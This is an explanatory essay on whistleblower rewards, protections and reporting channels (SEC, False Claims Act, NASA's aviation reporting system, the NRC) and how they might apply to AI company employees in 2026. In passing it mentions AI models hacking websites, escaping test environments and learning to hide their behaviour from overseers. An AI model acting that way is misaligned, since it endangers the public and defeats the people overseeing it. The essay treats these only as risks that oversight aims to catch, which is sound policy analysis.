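The House letter also describes two OpenAI employees who did speak up. Citing the *New York Times*, it said that months before the Hugging Face attack they had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, as Constantin reported. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The two employees had already spoken up despite any fear they had, so a stronger law against retaliation would not have changed the executives' answer.

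## Paying people who report

A whistleblower reward is a payment, usually a share of the money recovered, to a person whose report leads to a penalty. An employee who reports a hospital for cheating Medicare, the American health programme for older people, can become rich this way. No law offered a payment to the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. A reward can make up for career damage that retaliation law fails to prevent, but only after somebody in authority has investigated the report and won the case.

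### Two American reward programmes

The False Claims Act, first passed during the Civil War, lets private people sue companies that defraud the federal government. Lawyers call these qui tam suits, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. A suit usually goes like this:

1. The reporter files a complaint in federal court, nearly always through a lawyer. The court keeps it secret at first.
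2. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case.
3. If it takes over and recovers money, the reporter normally gets 15% to 25%. If it declines, the reporter can carry on alone for up to 30%, but such suits rarely recover much.

A company that loses owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim.

The SEC has run a simpler programme since Congress authorised it in 2010, in which whistleblowers send a tip and don't have to sue anyone. The information must be original, and the whistleblower must provide it before the agency asks for it. If it leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can claim 10% to 30% of what the agency collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one whistleblower whose information saved investigators a lot of time, but who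 received no payment with the final order because the agency had not yet collected anything.

Private suits under the False Claims Act reached a record 1,297 in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. These and earlier private suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year for False Claim Act Cases* puts the reporters' shares at over $330 million. That is about 6% of $5.3 billion, below the usual minimum of 15%, probably because companies hadn't yet paid much of the money. The total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, according to TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

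SEC payments to whistleblowers vary widely from year to year. They fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*). In 2026 they rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). A single award that April made up about a third of the year's total (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip*).

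Later awards may be smaller because the agency is penalising companies less. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, with about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, and calls this a continued decline. A percentage reward therefore depends on how willing the agency is to act, which the reporter can't control.

### Whether rewards expose or prevent fraud

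*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used roughly 800 news articles per case to trace who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In healthcare, the government pays many of the bills, so employees who report fraud can often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries.

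The difference remained after Dyck and his colleagues allowed for other characteristics of the industries, but it rests on few cases. The percentages imply that only about one fraud in nine was in healthcare, so the 41% probably represents about ten employees. The study also couldn't include frauds that nobody exposed.

Dyck and his colleagues found no evidence that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. The Act had been in force for only about two years when their sample ended, so their finding is weak evidence that protection doesn't work. But 82% of the employees they could name said their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Those who won qui tam suits received an average of $46.7 million, a much better reason to speak up than a doubtful claim for lost wages.

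Rewards may also deter fraud that nobody would have reported. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis estimated this effect for four Medicare fraud lawsuits, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025). The method, synthetic control, compares spending on the treatment or payment at issue with a weighted average of spending on others that had followed a similar path before the lawsuit. If spending falls below that average after the lawsuit, the difference is an estimate of the fraud the lawsuit prevented.

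The four lawsuits recovered $1.9 billion and prevented an estimated $18.9 billion in further spending. Rewards paid under the False Claims Act since 1986 totalled $4.29 billion, and all the lawsuits filed in 2018 cost the public less than $108.5 million. Leder-Luis concluded that the four cases had more than paid for the public costs of the whole programme.

That conclusion depends heavily on one lawsuit, about the extra payments hospitals receive for unusually expensive patients. This lawsuit accounts for $17.46 billion of the estimate, or 92%. The other three lawsuits together prevented about $1.4 billion in spending, which is still more than they recovered but much less than the total paid in rewards. Medicare also rewrote its rules for these extra payments in 2003, which may account for some of the saving.

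*Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* found a similar pattern for an investigation of hospitals that implanted unnecessary heart defibrillators. It estimates savings of $2.7 billion over ten years, compared with $280 million in settlements. The savings estimate measures the effect of enforcement, whether or not a reward prompted it.

Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's estimate that the SEC programme's reward provision made corporate financial fraud 12% to 22% less likely. If 5% of companies would otherwise have committed such fraud, the provision would have reduced the share to about 4%.

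### What rewarded whistleblowers say about the money

People who have received these rewards tend to say they didn't report for the money. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. All 26 had received a payment, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, and all said the prospect of it had not motivated them. The motive they mentioned most often was integrity. Some wanted to protect patients or see justice done, and five were afraid of taking the blame themselves.

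Some may have given the answer that made them look better, a limitation that Bankhead (2010) quotes from the study. But the answer could be true even if rewards increase reporting. Only six of the 26 set out to bring a qui tam suit. The others went to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had friends or relatives who urged them to sue. Rewards might therefore work mainly through lawyers, since a lawyer who will earn a share has good reason to ask a client with an employment dispute whether the company was also cheating the government, and to take the case of somebody who can't pay.

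The money didn't restore these people's careers. Of the 26, 22 had worked for the company they reported. Eighteen of those 22 said the company pressured them, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. Only two still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. The cases took almost five years on average, and one person remembered spending about 30 hours a week on theirs during the first few years. Most thought the payment was small for the time and damage, though 22 of the 26 still felt that what they had done was important. All of them had won, so people whose cases failed probably fared worse.

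### False reports, conscience and waiting

One objection to rewards is that they encourage false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Beri and Baker, who studied 30 whistleblowers, mention a common complaint that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips. Even 50 employees would each have to assess more than two tips every working day, and they could easily miss a good one.

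Deliberate lies are less of a problem, because a false report earns nothing unless it fools investigators. Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter mainly if the agency acts on them, since companies that expect to be fined anyway have less reason to obey the law. In an earlier version of their paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) concluded that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had not increased frivolous suits. The SEC can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. An AI agency would still need enough technical staff to tell a report of a dangerous model from a confused complaint.

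The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that rewards tempt employees to skip their company's reporting system. The institute's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would limit anyone who did so to 10% of the recovery and cap all awards at $15 million. But 18 of the 22 company insiders in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues had already tried to solve the problem internally, and the SEC may pay more to people who do. The cap wouldn't affect most of those drug company whistleblowers, though it might matter to an AI researcher who stands to lose more than $15 million in shares.

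Payment might also weaken people's moral motives, so that those who would have reported without payment come to see reporting as a business decision. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental results on this. They still favour rewards, partly because money was a motive in 27% of their cases, though few of those people had used a process that could pay them.

Payment also affects how much a listener should believe a warning. If Coxon had stood to gain a $10 million reward instead of giving up shares, the same warning would have been less convincing. This hardly matters in a fraud case, where an investigator can check invoices, but it matters more when a warning rests on the speaker's judgement about what a future model will do.

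Because a percentage reward grows with the penalty, it can also tempt people to wait. If a fraud would bring a $10 million penalty now and $30 million in two years, a 20% reward would rise from $2 million to $6 million. Waiting would pay more on average unless the chance of somebody else reporting first was above two-thirds, or above one-third if the agency halved the late reporter's share. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. Under the False Claims Act, the first person to file takes the lead role. These rules reduce the temptation most when many people at a company know about the fraud, but only three engineers might know about an AI containment failure.

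### What a reward would be worth to an AI researcher

Suppose a researcher can prove that her company has broken a safety law. She thinks there is a 60% chance that reporting it will cost her $3 million in future earnings, an expected loss of $1.8 million. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that her report will lead to a $50 million penalty, of which she would receive 20%, or $10 million. Her expected reward is therefore $0.5 million, so reporting would leave her $1.3 million worse off on average. To break even, she would need either an 18% chance of that penalty or a 5% chance of a $180 million one.

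A 5% chance may sound pessimistic, but it would be high for an ordinary tip. Leaving out the two people who sent 12,000 tips, the SEC received about 15,000 in 2025 and rewarded 48 people, or about 0.3%. (The awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so this is only a rough comparison.)

California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation and pays the reporter none of it. If it paid 20%, the researcher could receive $200,000, and a 5% chance of that is worth $10,000. Even a guaranteed 30% share would be only $300,000, a sixth of her expected loss. The SEC's rules wouldn't allow a reward for a single maximum penalty, because they require sanctions of more than $1 million.

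AI researchers are highly paid, so they have more to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. They add that the industry is small and close-knit, so someone who reports a company may lose friends as well as future employers. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of the penalty than the SEC does, unless the penalties are large enough to make up the difference. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

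Raising the penalty would help more than raising the percentage. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for makers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is $1.2 billion. A 20% reward would be $240 million, and even a 5% chance of it would be worth $12 million. The EU doesn't pay such rewards, but a percentage scheme could work in AI if legislators were willing to set fines that large.

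Some employees of AI companies might already qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department uses the law against contractors that knowingly break the cybersecurity requirements in their government contracts. If an AI company told the government that the model it was selling was secure, while knowing that outsiders could steal it, an engineer at the company might be able to sue. A loss of $100 million to the government could mean damages of $300 million, and a 20% reward would be $60 million. The engineer would have to show that the company had deceived the government, not just that its model was dangerous.

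American car workers have a reward programme closer to what an AI engineer would need. Since 2015, federal law has allowed payments of 10% to 30% of large penalties to people who report vehicle defects or breaches of safety rules. Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who reported problems with how the company handled engine recalls, received more than $24 million in 2021. But the money came from penalties for breaking recall and reporting rules, and AI developers are mostly not subject to such rules.

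Coxon would have earned nothing under any of these programmes, because they pay a share of the penalty and he didn't report a violation. Raising the share wouldn't have changed that, and it might lead employees to report small breaches that carry a fine, such as a missing document, instead of warning about a larger danger that is legal.

### Paying for warnings that expose no violation

Organisations have tried other ways, mostly outside AI, to support people whose warnings can't lead to a penalty.

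| Option | What it depends on | Who has tried something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounty | Somebody confirms a specified danger | The US State Department, for information about terrorists; Anthropic, for ways around a model's safeguards |
| Legal-defence fund | The person needs a lawyer | Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit that represented Frances Haugen |
| Income insurance | The person loses work because of a warning | South Korea, which can compensate some whistleblowers for lost wages |
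| Prize for an early warning | Later events or research support the warning | The Future of Life Institute, for scientists who warned about nuclear winter |
| Scored public forecasts | How close the stated probabilities are to what happens | US intelligence researchers, in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 |

A fixed bounty is the simplest replacement for a share of a penalty. A government could pay a set sum to anyone who proves that a model can escape its test environment, whether or not the company has broken a law. If the researcher thought there was a 50% chance that inspectors would confirm her report, the bounty would have to be $3.6 million to cover her expected loss. Few people would end their careers for the $15,000 that Anthropic offered outsiders in 2024 for defeating its safeguards. But a bounty of several million dollars could tempt an engineer to weaken a test environment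 and then collect the money for reporting it. Bounties also work much better for dangers that somebody can demonstrate today than for dangers that may appear in three years.

Legal-defence funds are cheaper and carry fewer risks. They don't replace lost income, but they let people get advice before they speak, when a lawyer can still stop them from revealing a trade secret or reporting to the wrong body. Donors can also set up these funds without waiting for a legislature to act.

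Income insurance addresses the researcher's problem most directly. A policy that replaced 80% of her $3 million loss would cut her expected cost from $1.8 million to $360,000 and cost the insurer $1.44 million on average. If one insured employee in 200 gave such a warning each year, the insurer could break even by charging each of them $7,200 a year, which a well-paid researcher could afford. But employees already planning to speak are the most likely to buy the policy. If one in ten buyers gave a warning each year, the break-even price would rise to $144,000, and employees with no plans to speak would not buy it.

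A group policy covering everyone at several companies could avoid that, but the companies would probably have to agree to it. The insurer would also have to decide whether an employee lost her job because of a warning or because of poor work, the same question that is disputed in retaliation cases. A charity or government could accept weaker proof than a court does and pay a year's salary while the dispute continued, though it would sometimes pay people who didn't deserve it.

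Prizes can reward warnings that don't involve a violation, but they usually come too late to help. When the Future of Life Institute honoured the nuclear winter scientists in 2022, one of them, Carl Sagan, had been dead for 25 years. Even a prize that comes in time isn't worth much in advance. A 10% chance of winning $1 million in ten years is worth about $61,000 today, discounted at 5% a year.

A prize for being right can also go to somebody who was only lucky. If 1,000 people each predict a different disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will be right and may seem to have special foresight. Such a prize would also tend to miss people whose warnings led to effective precautions, and nobody could award it after human extinction. A useful prize for AI warnings would therefore have to reward predictions about smaller events along the way, such as a model gaining access to real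 computers during a test.

Scored forecasts deal with luck by counting the failures too. Forecasters give probabilities for many events, and a common formula, the Brier score, takes the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one out of ten possible accidents happens. Somebody who gave each a 90% chance scores 0.73, while somebody who gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09. This penalises people who exaggerate every danger.

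This scoring method barely penalises people who deny every danger. Someone who gave all ten possible accidents a 0% chance scores 0.10, almost the same as the forecaster who was right about how common they were. Yet the difference between 0% and 10% could decide whether an official pays for a precaution. A scoring scheme for warnings should therefore also measure how much damage officials would have suffered by relying on each forecaster.

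Forecasting pays little and protects nobody's job, so it won't do much for a frightened employee. It can help the official who receives a warning, by showing how accurate the source has been before. An AI company could ask its staff for anonymous estimates of the probability that a model will escape a test environment in the next six months, then publish the median and, later, whether a model escaped. Nobody would have to accuse a manager or reveal a secret. After a few years, people outside the company would know how seriously to take the next forecast.

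## Making someone answer the warning

The two OpenAI employees who told executives about poor monitoring did what whistleblower laws try to encourage, and the executives still put speed first.

The case for protecting or paying whistleblowers depends on four claims:

1. Insiders know about dangers that outsiders can't see.
2. Fear of retaliation, or the cost of it, keeps many of them silent.
3. Protection or payment makes more of them speak.
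4. Once they speak, people with power act.

Insiders know more than outsiders about concrete facts, such as a failed test or a security hole, but they have less of an advantage in judging whether anybody can control superhuman AI. Fear keeps some of them quiet, but doubt that anyone would act was almost as common in Beri and Baker's 30 cases. Protection and payment probably produce more reports, including some false ones.

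Most of the laws and payments described so far rest on the assumption that people with power will act on the warnings. If they don't, extra reports achieve little.

### Harry Markopolos and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients believed they had about $65 billion. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, had concluded years earlier that Madoff's returns were impossible, after his employer asked him to copy the strategy. He sent versions of his analysis to the SEC in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that hardly varied and an unrealistic volume of options trading, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

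Markopolos didn't work for Madoff, so a law against employer retaliation would have made no difference to him. His case is mainly evidence about whether officials act on a good warning.

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general counted six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, including Markopolos's. The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations. Its staff came close to the truth several times, but never got an independent third party to confirm that Madoff's trades existed.

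| Inquiry | What the staff did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Looked for records from the depository that tracks who holds which shares | They got the records from Madoff, not the depository |
| First examination of 2004–05 | Drafted a letter asking a regulatory body for independent trading data | They never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | Asked the firm that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades, which reported no activity | An assistant director didn't follow this up, and the examiners said nobody told them |
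| Investigation of Markopolos's 2005 complaint | Asked whether Madoff held options on a certain date, and learned that he didn't | Nobody took it further |

The two examinations of 2004–05 ran at the same time in different offices, and neither office knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it.

Kotz described inexperienced teams who planned badly, looked for the wrong offence and accepted implausible answers. He found no evidence that staff had improper ties to Madoff that influenced their work, or that senior officials interfered. The staff who received Markopolos's 2005 complaint doubted it almost at once, turned down his offers of more evidence, and spent most of the investigation on side issues such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Meanwhile, private firms with no power to demand documents noticed the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

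The failure to send the letter is hard to defend under the rule for acting on uncertain warnings. If reviewing the data would have cost $100,000 in staff time, and finding the fraud then would have saved investors $1 billion, the review was worth doing at any chance of fraud above 1 in 10,000. A complaint from a respected hedge fund manager had prompted that examination, and one SEC manager said the complaint described signs of a Ponzi scheme.

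The failed inquiries also did some harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. Suppose an investor thought there was a 20% chance that Madoff was a fraud. A clean result should lower that to about 2% if the examination would catch a fraud 90% of the time, but only to about 18% if it would catch one 10% of the time. Investors could not tell which kind of examination the SEC had carried out.

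Kotz listed about 40 draft recommendations. Someone experienced in the subject should read a tip before the agency drops it, staff should interview the source of any credible complaint, and the agency should record who decided not to act and why. None of the recommendations was about getting more people to come forward. Congress created the SEC's reward programme the following year, partly in response to the scandal. A reward would have given Markopolos another reason to write, but it wouldn't have made the people reading his letters any more competent. (The SEC did also reorganise how it handles tips.)

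### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. The pilots' association AOPA's account is slightly different. It says United reported the incident, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it didn't know what to do with the information.

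NASA and the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report online or by post. It goes to NASA, which doesn't police aviation, and not to the FAA, which does.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
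3. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, and returns the strip of the form with the person's name on it as proof that they filed.
5. The studied reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days, broke the rule by accident, and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a person isn't competent or qualified. Immunity can't be the only reason people report, since about 42% of reports, according to AOPA, don't involve a broken rule.

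The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 every working day. It had received more than 2 million since it began. NASA issues roughly 120 to 160 alerts and notices a year, and over the ten years to 2023 it issued about one for every 600 reports. Most reports don't need an alert, and researchers can still find patterns in the database.

NASA has no authority to fix anything itself, and nobody has to follow its alerts. It gives examples of organisations that did respond: Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a large X on its pavement so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway, and the FAA promised to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they don't show how often an alert is followed by a fix.

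An AI version of this system could collect small failures that several companies have in common, such as a test environment that leaks in the same way. The people reporting would be harder to protect, though. Removing a name can hide a pilot when thousands might have made the same mistake on the same approach, but it won't hide an engineer if only three people knew about a flaw. The immunity would also protect engineers less. A pilot needs a licence that the FAA can suspend, whereas an AI engineer mainly fears the employer, who wouldn't have to honour the immunity unless a law or contract required it. And aviation reports are largely about unintended mistakes and hazards, while much of what worries AI employees is their managers' deliberate decisions.

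### A written answer at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for that kind of disagreement. An employee or contractor who thinks the agency has taken the wrong position can file a "differing professional opinion". Under a directive from the NRC (2023), they normally discuss the disagreement with managers first. If that doesn't settle it, they put the objection in writing, explain what could happen if the agency ignores it, and propose an alternative. They can also nominate experts to review the objection.

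A panel, normally of three people and including one of the nominees, then agrees with the employee on a summary of the dispute. This prevents the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. The employee's supervisor can't chair the panel. The panel also shouldn't consider the employee's qualifications or motives, which is sensible when it can check the evidence itself, because it then has little need to take the employee's word for anything.

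The panel's report is advisory. A senior manager makes the decision and must explain it to the employee in writing, in enough detail for an independent reader to understand. The agency aims to do all this within 135 business days, about six months, and to decide any appeal within another 77, but managers can get extensions. Contractors can't appeal.

One weakness is that the manager who decides normally runs the office that took the disputed position, though an appeal goes higher, to the agency's executive director or the commissioners. The procedure is also slow. Suppose NASA had had it in 1985, and Roger Boisjoly had used it when he wrote his letter about the O-rings at the end of July. The panel's report would have been due around the new year, and the decision in February, after Challenger launched on 28 January. Even so, a senior official would have had the report on the O-rings weeks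 before the launch.

Senior NRC officials can act immediately if an opinion seems to reveal an urgent danger. But reviewing every objection takes experts away from other work. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the agency hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

### Where AI employees could report in late 2026

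Employees at AI companies have more places to send a warning than they had two years ago, but few recipients have to reply.

| Channel | Who must reply to the person reporting, and when | Can it compel evidence? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The office gives updates, with no stated deadline | Yes | It can restrict or withdraw a model sold in the EU |
| New York attorney general | Nobody | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court, if the conduct is illegal |
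| Independent advice services | The adviser, but without a legal deadline | No | No |
| Company channels under California's SB 53 | The company, every month | Only from its own staff | Yes, if managers agree |
| Outside evaluators | Nobody | No | No |
| Federal Trade Commission | Nobody, though companies must answer the agency by the date in each demand | Yes | If the agency shows that a practice is unfair or deceptive |

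The European channel is the strongest on paper. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened the channel at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the people who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions and track their report's progress through a secure inbox. Anyone else has to use a separate complaints form and give their name.

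The earliest users of the European tool took a risk, since legal protection was due to start only in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out. The Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to start at the same time. These powers let it demand documents, test a model, fine its maker, and have the model taken off the European market. Taking a model off the market would do little about a dangerous test of an unreleased model in San Francisco.

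On 17 September 2026, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes her powers, most of which concern illegal practices such as hacking, fraud and careless data security. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the state's RAISE Act, which will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Until then, her office may be able to do little more than listen sympathetically when an engineer reports that an employer is doing something dangerous but lawful.

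Before AI insiders approach any official, independent advisers such as Koch and his colleagues can help them decide whether and how to speak. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also lets insiders question outside experts anonymously, without revealing company secrets. An expert might tell a worried engineer that the problem is harmless, or that it is worse than she thought. Her company can ignore this advice, but she can use it to write a better report.

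Rules on companies' internal reporting channels come closest to creating a legal duty to answer a warning. SB 53 requires large developers to let the safety staff covered by the law report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to update them every month on the investigation and any action taken. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers at least every three months, which makes it harder for one manager to suppress a warning. But a company can satisfy the monthly duty by writing that it has investigated and disagrees.

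Outside evaluators may hear things that staff won't tell their managers. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access, but evaluators have no legal right to it under those promises, and each company still controls what they see. The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, could also make employees wary of talking to evaluators. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating METR as well as the companies, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

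### The FTC's demands

The FTC can demand answers from AI companies and, if a company refuses, ask a court to order it to comply. In its inquiry, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

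The inquiry began in the summer, before Coxon resigned, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so his warning didn't start it. His resignation may have added to the pressure for subpoenas, but so did the incidents in which AI models hacked websites.

The FTC has broad authority over business practices that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, but this authority doesn't fit the danger very well. A case against a company that knowingly advertised unreliable safeguards as reliable would be fairly ordinary. But as with securities law, a company that is open about a danger hasn't deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to argue that building the model is unfair to consumers. Even so, Anthropic told investors that the inquiry might lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

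In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to notify the government immediately when incidents occur, and to fix them. The order covers only incidents that have already happened, so it doesn't require anyone to answer an employee who expects a failure next month.

None of these channels automatically pauses a disputed test while somebody examines the warning. An automatic pause would be easy to overuse. If a company had 3,000 employees and one in 100 triggered a one-week pause each year, its work would stop for 30 weeks. If an outside engineer first had to find each warning credible, and did so for three of the 30, work would stop for three weeks. The engineer would need to be available within a day or two, and a company would probably agree to this arrangement only if the law required it.

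### What answering warnings costs

Answering everyone properly takes time that an agency could spend on investigations. An office with ten investigators who each work 220 days a year can complete 110 investigations a year if each takes 20 days of one person's time. If it must also send 600 people a reasoned reply, and each reply takes a day, it can complete only 80. It could save much of that time by sending a short reply to vague complaints and a full one to anyone who provides a test log, a document or a claim that staff can check.

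Even a respected system can run short of staff. Some years ago, the director of the aviation system told InvestigateWest that the system's funding had not risen since 1997 and that about ten part-time experts reviewed the reports. If ten people still did that work in 2023, and two read each report, each reviewer would have had about 80 reports to read every working day.

More staff won't help much if they don't understand the subject. The SEC had Markopolos's analysis and still missed the fraud, and an official who has never trained a language model could just as easily misread evidence that one has learned to hide its behaviour. People who could interpret such evidence correctly can earn far more at AI companies. An agency can borrow experts from universities and testing organisations, but many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to. Using them and disclosing the connection is probably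 better than relying on independent people who can't interpret the evidence.

Industry influence can also make an answer worthless, and sending the warning to people who didn't make the disputed decision only partly protects against this. Politicians can apply pressure too. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to keep receiving a disproportionate share of the government's attention. If an agency goes easy on a company because of lobbying, or goes after it because the president dislikes it, the agency's response won't depend on how dangerous the company's models are.

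### When experts disagree

A competent and independent office would still struggle with the most serious warnings about AI, because no document in any company's files can settle whether a superhuman system would turn against people. Markopolos's main claim was easy to check, since one letter to the right place could have settled whether Madoff's trades existed.

The NRC's procedure has had a milder version of this problem. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could survive the shaking they might cause. A panel reviewed his case and disagreed, the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Peck got a reasoned answer, and outsiders could read both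 sides, but the procedure couldn't prove which side was right. No major earthquake has tested the plant since, but such earthquakes are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence about the risk.

A duty to answer warnings can make disagreements more useful. Suppose a safety engineer says there is a 10% chance that the next model will escape its test environment, and her manager says 0.1%. If the manager has to write down his reasons, he may reveal that he is relying on a monitoring system that she knows has failed twice. They can then discuss the monitoring system, which can be tested, before the larger question of the risk to humanity. The manager can also state in advance what would change his mind, such as one successful escape in 100 trial runs. If the model then escapes in the fortieth run, he will find it much harder to dismiss the result.
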